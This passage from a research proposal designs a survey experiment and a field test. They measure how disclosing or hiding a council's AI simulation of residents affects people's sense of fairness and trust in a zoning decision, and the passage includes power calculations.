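Researchers could test these effects with a survey experiment about a zoning decision. They would first ask people whether they want duplexes in their neighbourhood, then describe a council that decides against their wishes. Germann et al. (2022) used the same approach to study mini-publics, with everyone losing and the final decision made either by politicians or by referendum. Each person would read one of six versions:

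| Version | What the council did before deciding | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took advice from staff and consulted nobody | The starting point for comparison |
| 2 | Held an ordinary consultation | How much consultation adds to version 1 |
| 3 | Announced a simulation to find objections, then held the same consultation | The cost of disclosure, compared with version 2 |
| 4 | Announced a simulation and held no consultation | Whether people prefer it to version 1, and how far it falls short of version 2 |
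| 5 | Did the same as in version 3, but hid the simulation until a newspaper revealed it | The cost of exposure, compared with version 3 |
| 6 | Asked a citizens' jury for advice | How a simulation compares with a mini-public |

Readers of version 3 should also see a newspaper article about the simulation, so that versions 3 and 5 differ only in whether the council had been open about it. In versions 3 and 4, half the readers could learn that the agents had closely matched real residents in a test. In an experiment with 1,308 people, Germann found that a mini-public can make a decision process seem considerably more legitimate, but that even minor biases in its membership matter. People may care about a simulation's accuracy in the same way.

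Afterwards, participants would rate the fairness of the process, their trust in the council and how well they understood the decision. They would also say whether residents had been heard, whether they would accept the result and whether they would sign a petition for a referendum. They would then judge a second decision that the same council made without AI, to test whether distrust had spread. A follow-up a month later would test whether the effects lasted.

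Researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 0.2, that is about 390 people per version, or roughly 2,400 in total. For a difference of 0.15, the total is about 4,200. Comparing the two halves of versions 3 and 4 would take more people.

The people in this experiment would still have nothing at stake, so a city that had already published a simulation could run a second test during a real consultation. It would send every household the usual invitation to comment, with a link to the full record of the simulation, but only half of the letters, chosen at random, would mention the simulation in the text. The city could expect to detect a drop in the response rate from 2.5% to 2.2% if the mailing was as large as Lakewood's 2024 survey and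 drew a similar response. It could then ask a random sample of both groups, including people who hadn't replied, how fair they thought the final decision was.
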